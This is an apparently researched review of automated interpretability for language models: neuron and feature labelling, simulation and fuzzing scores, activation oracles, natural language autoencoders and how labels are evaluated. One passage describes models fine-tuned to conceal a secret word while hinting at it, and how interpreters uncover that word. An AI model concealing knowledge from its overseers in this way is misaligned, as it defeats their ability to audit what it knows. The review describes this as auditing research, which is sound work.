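To rank the candidate labels, Choi and colleagues needed a simulator that used little enough compute to run on all of them. A model that simulates from a prompt alone has to be large, and its prompt has to be long. They instead fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly from a label and a text. They tested each label on 20 texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, which penalise labels that are too broad.

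### Why the simulator needed two stages of training

A simulator should learn from accurate labels paired with real activations. But accurate labels are expensive to write by hand, and Choi and colleagues needed a simulator to tell which of their automatic labels were accurate. They got around this in two stages.

They first trained a simulator on randomly chosen candidate labels, including bad ones, for about 2,100 neurons. A bad label gives little information about where a neuron is active, so this simulator probably learned to rely on labels less than it should, but it was still good enough to rank candidates. They then sampled 2,000 new neurons, used the simulator to choose the best candidate for each exemplar set, and trained the final simulator on the chosen labels, which were closer to the accurate ones it was supposed to follow.

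Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between labels and activations that make no sense to people, and so give high scores to labels that people find less useful.

### Turning the winners into an interpreter

Training a model to write the best label directly, a form of distillation, could avoid the need to write dozens of candidates for every neuron. Choi and colleagues generated 50 candidates for each set of exemplars from 2,000 neurons, kept the best ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce them from the exemplars.

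The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini then labelled every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote 25 candidate labels for each set of exemplars, and the simulator picked the best. The researchers then used the labels of 8,000 of these neurons to train an interpreter with 8 billion weights, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. This interpreter scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but the published labels come from GPT-4o-mini because the researchers could run it faster.

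Adding more candidates improves the result by less and less. The mean score of the best candidate followed a power law closely enough that a curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates predicted the results for up to 50. Diminishing returns are to be expected, because a new candidate helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. If the candidates are independent attempts of varying quality, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the fiftieth has a one in fifty chance. The improvement also tends to shrink as the best score approaches the highest the interpreter can achieve.

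Distillation raised this limit. Choi and colleagues estimated that without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini would need 150 candidates to match the score it reached with 50 after fine-tuning. Adding more solved examples and asking the model to reason step by step, both common ways to improve a prompt, made the results worse. The researchers suspect that both changes made the candidates more alike.

### Comparison with a human expert

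To compare these labels with human ones, four people wrote labels for several neurons. The highest scorer, a member of the research team, then labelled 100 randomly chosen neurons. This person and the interpreter worked from the same pool of exemplars, and labelled only the positive or only the negative activations of each neuron. The table gives their mean scores on texts that neither had used to write or choose labels.

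| Simulator | Automatic labels | Human labels | Neurons where the automatic label scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The researchers included the prompted simulator because the fine-tuned one had learned from automatic labels and might be biased towards their style. The automatic labels still did better with the prompted simulator, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02, compared with p = 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the fine-tuned simulator).

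The comparison was slightly uneven because the human could see the simulator's scores and revise, but wrote only about three labels per neuron, while the interpreter generated 25. Only the best label from each counted. Because only one human expert took part, the result supports the claim that the automatic labels are about as good as a skilled person's by this measure, but not that they are better than people's labels in general.

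The table also shows how much the score depends on the simulator. The same automatic labels scored 0.61 with one and 0.38 with the other. The 0.61 and the mean of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL come from studies that used different simulators, subject networks and texts, so the difference between them does not show that labels became four times better.

### What the labels cost

Writing labels for all 458,752 neurons cost Choi and colleagues $15,951, and running the simulator cost $5,174. The total is about $0.046 per neuron, including both of its labels and all the rejected candidates. The breakdown does not list the cost of running the subject network over the text to collect exemplars, which would rise with the size of the network.

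The human expert took 6 hours to label 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes each. At that speed, labelling the whole network would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. This estimate assumes one label per neuron, so labelling both the positive and negative activations would take twice as long.

Crowd workers would be much faster. At the speed and pay of MILAN's annotators, describing each neuron once would take 3,800 hours and cost about $36,700. Text exemplars would probably take longer to study than MILAN's images, but the comparison suggests that automatic labelling is not dramatically cheaper than the cheapest human labelling. Its bigger advantage may be that every label is tested against the neuron's activations.

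### A cheaper method for features

Cost matters even more for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues worked with autoencoders with 131,000 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They reduced the cost by writing one label per feature and replacing simulation with simpler tests.

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline runs the subject network and its autoencoder on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. To label a feature, it shows 40 examples to Llama 3.1 70B, which has no special training for this job. Each example is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted and their activations listed afterwards. They estimate that writing labels this way costs $200 per million features.

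The choice of examples affects the label. When the researchers used only the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range produced labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be informative.

The research group EleutherAI, where Paulo and colleagues developed the pipeline, illustrates the problem with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Simulation can still give the broad label a high score, because marking every "stop" produces few errors if the word rarely appears in other contexts in the test texts.

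Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a way of sorting texts into those that activate the feature and those that do not. Their detection test checks whether the label identifies the right kind of text, by having a language model read the label and decide whether each text activates the feature. Their fuzzing test checks whether the label identifies the right tokens, by highlighting certain tokens in each text and having the model decide whether the highlighting is correct. The costs below are estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, using Llama 3.1 70B.

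| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |

The less compute-intensive kind of simulation requires the probabilities the model assigns to its prompt tokens, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide.

Fuzzing costs less than simulation and does not seem to score labels any worse. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted various texts, then compared these ratings with the automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 labels, the differences may not be reliable, but there is no sign that simulation scores agree better with people's ratings.

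Even with these savings, checking the labels costs about 30 times as much as writing them. A label that has also gone through fuzzing costs around 0.7 cents, not including the cost of training the autoencoder. Choi and colleagues spent 4.6 cents per neuron, but they wrote many candidate labels and also covered negative activations.

Features also scored significantly higher than neurons in these tests. Choi and colleagues still labeled neurons, because they found them useful without the extra computation an autoencoder requires. They ran into the usual drawback that a neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

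### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods give a neuron more than one label. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asks GPT-4o for broad descriptions of a neuron, splits these into separate conditions, and groups similar ones. GPT-4o then revises a label for each group up to five times, using scores from a fine-tuned simulator as feedback. The method found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Revision raised the mean score by about 0.05 to 0.10.

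These gains are relative to the same method without revision, and the researchers studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer instead of a random sample. More labels are not always clearer. The single-label method described one neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, often near the name of a university. The three labels from Liu and colleagues were the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These overlap heavily and do not look like three separate concepts.

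Other methods give the interpreter information about a neuron's effects, because a neuron can respond to a messy mix of texts while consistently promoting a recognisable set of next words. *ADAG* (2026) describes groups of neurons by both the input tokens that activate them and the output tokens they promote or suppress. One group is active on "Dallas" and promotes "Texas" and the names of Texan cities, so its short label is "Texas". ADAG uses a separate simulator to test the description of the outputs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also shows a language model both kinds of evidence, but its prompt includes a warning that output tokens can be noisy.

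Researchers have also changed how labels are scored. A model may find its own labels unusually easy to use, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two models from different developers write labels and test each other's. It also includes harder test texts, on which the labelled feature is inactive but a similar feature is active, so a vague label is more likely to fail. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the scorer predict how strongly a feature responds to a whole document, which tests the label on weak activations as well as strong ones.

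It may also help to change the subject network so that its neurons are easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested networks by having GPT-4o-mini label 100 random neurons, then use each label to predict which of 20 texts activated the neuron. Accuracy was 0.866 for a network that limits how many of its units can be active at once and 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width, where guessing would give 0.5. This is a large improvement with no change to the interpreter, but it does not help anyone who wants to inspect an existing network.

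A more radical approach trains the interpreter without labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a system in which one model turns a network's activations into text and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. After some initial training on examples, the quality of the reconstruction is the reward for the model that writes the text.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) still uses Transluce's older neuron labels to study how the model responds to ethical questions. It points out a weakness in one of Transluce's tools, which groups neurons and summarises their labels in a title. Unlike the individual labels, these titles have not been tested against activations.

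### Which interpreters learned from labelled neurons?

Most interpreters for language models have not been trained on neurons. Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists mainly general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini, as the source of labels. The table compares the main interpreters discussed so far.

| Interpreter | What it labels | Training on labels |
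|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Neurons in image networks | Human labels for neurons |
| GPT-4, used by Bills and colleagues | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | None, only prompted |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, used by Choi and colleagues | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The best automatic labels for 2,000 neurons |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, used by Choi and colleagues | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Automatic labels for 8,000 neurons |
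| Llama 3.1 70B, used by Paulo and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder features | None, only prompted |
| Interpreters in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Sparse autoencoder features | Existing labels for features, not neurons |
| GPT-4o, used by Liu and colleagues | Neurons in three language models | None, though the simulator is fine-tuned |

The interpreters trained by Choi and colleagues come closest to the original proposal, but they learned from automatic labels rather than human-written ones. The researchers trained and tested them on different neurons, but all the neurons came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like MILAN, these interpreters work from exemplars, so they could also run on a much larger network, but their published scores don't measure how accurate the labels would be there.

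## Can an interpreter read a network's activations directly?

An interpreter can read a network's activations directly, and does so fairly accurately when it began as a copy of that network. Reading a different network is harder, because the same list of numbers can mean different things in two networks. Interpreters that work from exemplars mostly avoid this problem.

An interpreter that reads activations directly doesn't need a new set of exemplars for every neuron or feature. It can also describe a network's state at one moment, such as just before a chatbot answers a question, whereas a neuron's label describes what the neuron responds to in general.

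### A vector in place of a word

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Since the layers only receive vectors, a researcher can replace the vector for one token with a vector from somewhere else, and the model will process it like any other.

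Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used this trick to make a model describe its own activations without any training. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the activation vector at one token and one layer.
2. Give the same model a new prompt, which contains a placeholder and a request to summarise the message.
3. Overwrite the placeholder's vector at an early layer with the saved one.
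4. Let the model write its answer as usual.

They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights. The saved vector can come from a late layer even though step 3 inserts it at an early one. They suggest this works because every layer adds to the same running total, so vectors from different layers have a common form.

One difficulty is that a language model tends to keep writing. If a vector stands for Mount Everest, the model may add that it "is a popular tourist attraction", which it knows from its training and did not get from the vector. The researchers therefore score each word of the description:

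relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

A high score means inserting the vector made the word more likely, while a low score suggests the model would have written the word anyway.

To test the descriptions, the researchers had the model read about events in a text-based game. They then inserted the activation vector from the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states of that object. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) trained on 100 labelled examples did about as well. Unlike a probe, which can answer only the question it was trained for, SelfIE can respond to any request.

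### Training on labelled features

SelfIE relies on a model to interpret a kind of input it was not trained on. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by researchers at Transluce and MIT, instead trains a model to interpret such inputs. The main subject network is Llama-3.1-8B, and the training data are labels for sparse autoencoder features, about 131,000 per layer.

Each feature is a direction v in the residual stream. Its activation on a token is the dot product of v with the token's activation vector h, which is large when the two point the same way. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website, where a language model had written them from exemplars. The interpreter doesn't see the exemplars. It receives v in place of a word, in a question such as "What does v mean at layer 12?", and learns to write the label. Training minimises

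loss = −E[log p(label | Πv, ℓ)],

where p is the probability that the interpreter gives to the known label, ℓ is the layer and E is the average over the training features. Π is a matrix that converts vectors from the width of the subject network to the width of the interpreter. For example, activation vectors have 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger model needs a Π with 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns. The researchers train a separate Π for each layer of the subject network, along with the interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't need one to read itself.

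The baseline is a nearest-neighbour rule. It gives a new feature the label of the training feature whose direction has the highest dot product with the new feature's direction. An interpreter has to beat this rule to show that it has learned more than which features are similar.

The researchers held out 50 features per layer for testing, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each predicted label matched the one on Neuronpedia. They also computed simulation scores. In a harder test, they replaced the features with full activation vectors from ordinary web text. These vectors combine many features and have no existing labels. The table gives all scores on a scale where 100 is perfect.

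| Interpreter | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulation | Full activations, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
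| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| The Neuronpedia labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Training clearly helps on held-out features. Labels from the trained Llama-3.1-8B get a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it learned from. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms about computation, while the trained interpreter wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The researchers examined 100 answers that the judge had scored at zero, and blamed poor original labels for 43.5% and ordinary mistakes by the interpreter for about 27%. An interpreter can evidently label features correctly despite scattered errors in its training labels, though it would presumably learn any error that the labels made consistently.

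On full activations, however, Qwen3-8B and both versions of Llama-3.1-70B did worse than both the nearest-neighbour rule and an untrained Llama-3.1-8B using SelfIE. A rough translation may be enough for held-out features, because they come from the same autoencoders as the training features, but full activations are less like anything in the training data.

### Why a larger model can be a worse interpreter

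Llama-3.1-70B is much more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, so a lack of general ability can't explain the larger model's low scores. The interpreter also doesn't need to be the same model as the subject, since Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with nearly the same training, did just as well. An interpreter's performance seems to depend on whether its own activations resemble the subject's.

The positions in an activation vector have no fixed meaning. Two networks might both have a direction for brass instruments, but it could be (0.9, 0.1) in one and (−0.3, 0.8) in the other. Both networks work because each one's later layers learned to use its own coordinates. An interpreter that learned the first network's coordinates will misread the second network's activations.

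Using vectors of the same length doesn't solve this. Qwen3-8B's activation vectors also have 4,096 numbers, but their average similarity to Llama-3.1-8B's on the same text was 0.1%. Similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 21% for Llama-3.1-70B with its pre-trained projection. The scores on full activations follow the same order, but four models are too few to establish a general rule.

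Coordinates seem to vary much less between the layers of a single network. When the researchers gave the interpreter the wrong layer number, about three-quarters of the tokens in its labels stayed the same.

The pre-trained projection is an attempt to translate one network's coordinates into another's before teaching the interpreter to write labels. The researchers ran both models on the same web text and chose Π to make the distance

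‖h(interpreter) − Πh(subject)‖

as small as possible. This step needs no labels. For Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the judge's score from 63.9 to 74.1 and the simulation score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

Some of this improvement may come from how the researchers trained the larger model. They used LoRA, which adjusts a model through a small number of added weights, and applied it to the projection too. A projection that started out random may therefore have stayed largely random. LoRA does not otherwise seem to hurt performance, since Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same with LoRA as with full training. Qwen3-8B still scored only 21.1 on full activations with full training, so the coordinate problem is probably real even if the random-projection result exaggerates it.

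If the proposed interpreter reads vectors, someone has to fit a map from a new network's coordinates to the ones the interpreter was trained on before it can label that network. Fitting the map may take little compute, but the map can translate only what both networks represent. If the large network has a direction with no counterpart in the interpreter's coordinates, the map will still convert it to some vector, and the interpreter may confidently describe the wrong concept.

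The scores for features may not carry over to single neurons, which sit inside a layer, not in the residual stream. In early experiments, the researchers tried features from parts of Llama-3.1-8B other than the residual stream, and the interpreters struggled to learn the labels. The researchers suspect that a vector has to come from the same kind of place in the model as the one where it is inserted.

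### How many labels a model needs to read itself

A model that reads its own activations also needs fewer labels than a different model does. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the test, while Qwen3-8B reached between 24% and 66%. On full activations, that is a simulation score of about 44 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

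That is about 32,000 labels, not far above the 20,000 neurons that people described for MILAN, so human annotators could label enough features to train such an interpreter. But the result counts against the original proposal. If a network is its own best interpreter, labelling a small sample of the large network's features and training a copy of that network on them might work better than any interpreter trained on a small network.

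Experiments with Google's Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern with lower scores. Gemma-2-9B scored 43 with the judge when it described its own held-out features, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 57. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34, barely ahead of the best nearest-neighbour rule at 33, and SelfIE scored 24. The instruction-trained version's lead suggests that skill at answering the question can matter as well as similar activations. In the Llama experiments, instruction training brought no such advantage.

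### Training without labelled features

A model can learn to read activations from feature labels, but several newer methods use training data that researchers can produce in much larger amounts.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer any question about one or more activation vectors. The training answers come from the text that produced the vectors, so nobody has to study the network first. Some questions are about the instructions a chatbot received, and others have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a review is positive. A third task is to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the vectors. The researchers also tried adding labels for sparse autoencoder features, but left them out because the results were mixed.

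Where SelfIE replaces the placeholder's vector, an activation oracle adds to it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's vector and v is the one to interpret. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that vectors from different sources have the same strength. SelfIE is sensitive to this strength, so its scores in the table above are the best of five attempts.

A major worry about such interpreters is text inversion. An activation vector contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an interpreter could reconstruct the text and answer from that, without learning anything about what the network does with the text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a related result. An interpreter trained to predict how a change to Qwen3-8B's activations would affect its output was exactly right 64% of the time, while a version that saw the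 text but not the activation vector was right 60% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word is not in the text, so reconstructing the text cannot reveal it directly. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The researchers warn that oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to say when they are unsure.

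In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce vague and invented answers. They had another model split step-by-step reasoning written by Qwen3-8B into two parts, then write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first but that the activations might help answer. These questions, and three changes to the training text and the way the oracle receives vectors, raised the score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. However, they describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial.

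The researchers also found that answers were more reliable when repeated attempts agreed. On the secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% were correct, but this left answers for only 19.4% of the cases. Someone labelling a large network might accept that, since a missing label is often less harmful than a wrong one.

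In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce argues more broadly for this kind of training, in which researchers choose a task that a model can do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, then train the model on it at scale. His example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which learns to predict a network's behaviour from its activations. One part compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and another uses only that list to make predictions or answer questions. People can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on. Steinhardt argues that the method should improve with more data and computation, but his essay does not compare subject networks of different sizes.

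### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder learns from the activations themselves. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The reward is based on how well the reconstructor does this. Both models start as copies of the subject network, so they begin with the same activation space. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

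According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions start out uninformative and become more informative as the reconstruction improves. The method resembles simulation scoring, except that the autoencoder predicts a whole vector for one token instead of one neuron's activations across many tokens.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the text the subject network was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such claims does not fall with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that longer training could worsen performance on some auditing tasks. They reduced the number of false claims with several extensions, which also let the system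 use activations from more than one layer and token.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) traces part of the problem to the reward. Suppose one description fits activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another fits activations at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The reconstructor's best single guess for either is (0, 0), with the same average error, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

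### Moving an interpreter to another network

Researchers have applied these methods to subject networks of different sizes. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for models with 8, 9 and 70 billion weights, and for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists released versions for open models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

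In each case, however, the interpreter learned from the same network it later read, as it did in the Llama and Gemma experiments with labelled features. The results show that the training methods work at several sizes, but none of the experiments tested whether an interpreter trained on a small network can read a large one.

The closest this work comes to testing transfer is using an interpreter trained on one network to read fine-tuned copies of it. The oracles did this with the secret-word models, having trained only on the original network. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test with verbalizers. Three copies of one network, each with a different secret word, received the same text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. It named another copy's word at no more than 2.8% of positions. Fine-tuning probably doesn't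 change a network's coordinates much, so this transfer is far easier than moving to a larger network.

Transfer is also less necessary when the training data are this easy to produce. Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90, on a faster type of GPU, for Llama-3.3-70B. Because training takes so little compute, a developer with access to a large network can train an interpreter on it directly, without needing labels from a smaller one.

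*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closest to testing the move from small to large. Its interpreter is a Qwen3-4B model with an adapter, a small network that translates a subject's activation vector into a series of vectors the interpreter can read. Training has two stages:

1. The adapter learns to translate activations well enough for the interpreter to reconstruct the text that produced them.
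2. The adapter and the interpreter learn together to answer questions about that text, such as what a person's profession was.

To move the interpreter to a new subject, the researchers froze it and trained only a new adapter. They compared this with training both the interpreter and the adapter on the new subject. The table shows how similar the interpreter's answers were to the correct ones, measured by BERTScore.

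| Subject network | Interpreter trained on the same subject | Interpreter trained on the other subject, with a new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.369 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.344 | 0.347 |

Moving the interpreter from the 4-billion-weight subject to the 8-billion-weight one lowered its score by 0.023, and moving it the other way did not lower the score. For comparison, SelfIE scored −0.136 on Llama-3.1-8B, and an activation oracle trained on that model scored 0.362. Skill at answering questions about activations therefore seems to carry over quite well once a new adapter accounts for the new subject's coordinates. The trained interpreter was much worse at recalling facts when the researchers removed the adapter, so the adapter does supply information from the subject.

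A small interpreter can also save computation. For a Gemma subject with 12 billion weights, each pass through the second stage's training data took 11.6 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-weight interpreter and 26.5 when the subject served as its own interpreter. The smaller interpreter's results were only slightly worse. Larger subjects were not consistently harder to read. With full training on each subject, the best score came from Yi-1.5-34B, the largest of the four subjects compared.

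This is encouraging for the proposal, but the task was to recover information from passages of at most 64 tokens, not to label neurons or features. An interpreter can recover that information well without knowing any concept that only the larger network has, because the answers are in the text. The larger network in the transfer test was only twice the size of the smaller one, and the new adapter had to be trained on the larger network's activations. Each further layer or network would need another adapter.

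## How can one tell whether a label is right?

Researchers have to judge a neuron's label from indirect evidence, because nobody knows in advance what a neuron in a trained network responds to. They mainly use four kinds of test, and a wrong label can pass any one of them.

| Test | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Whether people write similar labels, or think the label fits the neuron's exemplars | Mistakes that people also make |
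| Prediction | Whether the label predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs | Inputs too rare to appear in the test |
| Generation | Whether new inputs made from the label activate the neuron | Other things that activate the neuron |
| Intervention | Whether changing the neuron's activation changes the network's output as the label implies | Effects on tasks that the researchers did not try |

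Only the test of agreement with people requires human work on every neuron. Researchers can automate the other tests and run them on an unlabelled network, which is the situation the proposal is meant for.

### Precision and recall

A label loses precision when it fits inputs that don't activate the neuron, and loses recall when it leaves out inputs that do.

precision = inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron / all inputs that fit the label

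recall = inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron / all inputs that activate the neuron

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as an example. Suppose researchers test it on "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "pizza" and "$5.75", and the neuron activates on "2000", "2001" and "pizza". Four inputs fit the label and two of them activate the neuron, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Three inputs activate the neuron and two of them fit the label, so recall is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

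### Agreement with people

Comparing a label's wording with a human label is quick but unreliable, as the high score of the label "depictions" showed. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) found in *FIND* that asking a language model whether two descriptions agree was less sensitive to small differences, such as "transportation" versus "road transportation", than testing the descriptions on examples.

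Another approach is to show people a neuron's exemplars and ask whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes this as perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels. It measures only recall, because the raters never see inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive, so a label as broad as "objects" could get a perfect score. It also measures recall only on the neuron's strongest activations.

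### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from its exemplars, the images that activate it most strongly. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn, recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) on each image, and calculated the exemplars' share of the total change.

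| Images included, strongest activations first | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

MILAN bases each label on 15 images. Each accounts for nearly nine times as much of the neuron's effect as an average image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of it.

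Judging a label only by a neuron's exemplars, the inputs that activate it most strongly, can be misleading because weaker activations often have different causes. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. People who saw only its exemplars would probably rate "snow and skiing" as an excellent label, even though it leaves out the animals.

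In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people judge labels on images from a neuron's whole range of activations. Raters saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the concept. The researchers then estimated the correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activations, so people did the job that a simulator usually does.

Checking every image in this way is expensive. In the 2025 version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $600 to have three people do it for a single label. A small random sample would be cheaper, but most concepts are so rare that it might not contain a single example. The researchers instead chose each image x with a probability q(x) that depends on how informative it is likely to be:

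q(x) ∝ |a(x) × c(x) + ε|

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation and c(x) is an estimate of whether the image shows the concept, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate comes from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The small constant ε gives every image some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven sampling, the researchers weighted each image by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in a purely random sample.

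Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a trial run. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 images out of 1,000 show the concept, a rater with this error rate will correctly select about 9 of them and wrongly select about 129 others, so an image the rater selects has only a 6% chance of showing the concept. The researchers used Bayes' rule to allow for this. If three raters all select an image and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 75%.

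The labels did poorly on this test. Oikarinen and colleagues report average correlations of about 0.2 at best, or about 4% of the variation in activations. Labels from recent methods based on large language models, including Describe-and-Dissect, did not outperform those from simpler methods, although people had clearly rated Describe-and-Dissect's labels highest when Bai and colleagues asked them to judge labels against exemplars alone. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the recent methods' results to the focus on strong activations, which makes labels too specific, and to the uneven quality of the labels.

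A correlation of 0.2 is less bad than it looks, because a judgement that a concept is present or absent can't match every difference in how strongly a neuron activates. The ranking of methods also calls for some caution, because the evaluation may have favoured Linear Explanations, which produced the best labels in the 2025 version. Oikarinen and Weng's method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. One variant uses SigLIP to find the concepts, and the evaluation also used SigLIP to choose images.

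### Predicting activations on new text

Simulation scoring tests a label on more than the exemplars, but it can still give a high score to a label that is too broad, as with "the word stop". For GPT-2 XL, OpenAI tested each label on five texts that strongly activated the neuron and only five random texts. Random texts rarely contain the words that would show a label is too broad.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited OpenAI's labels by deliberately looking for such words. The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. (They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than OpenAI did.) For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. To find what each label left out, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether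 they fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

On average, about a third of the inputs that fit a label did not activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit its label (recall 0.50). For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

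The labels did contain real information. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, while labels paired with neurons at random scored 0. The audit was also strict. It counted any activation above zero, so a label that accurately described a neuron's strong activations would lose recall for leaving out very weak ones. Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but a correlation would be hard to detect because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1.

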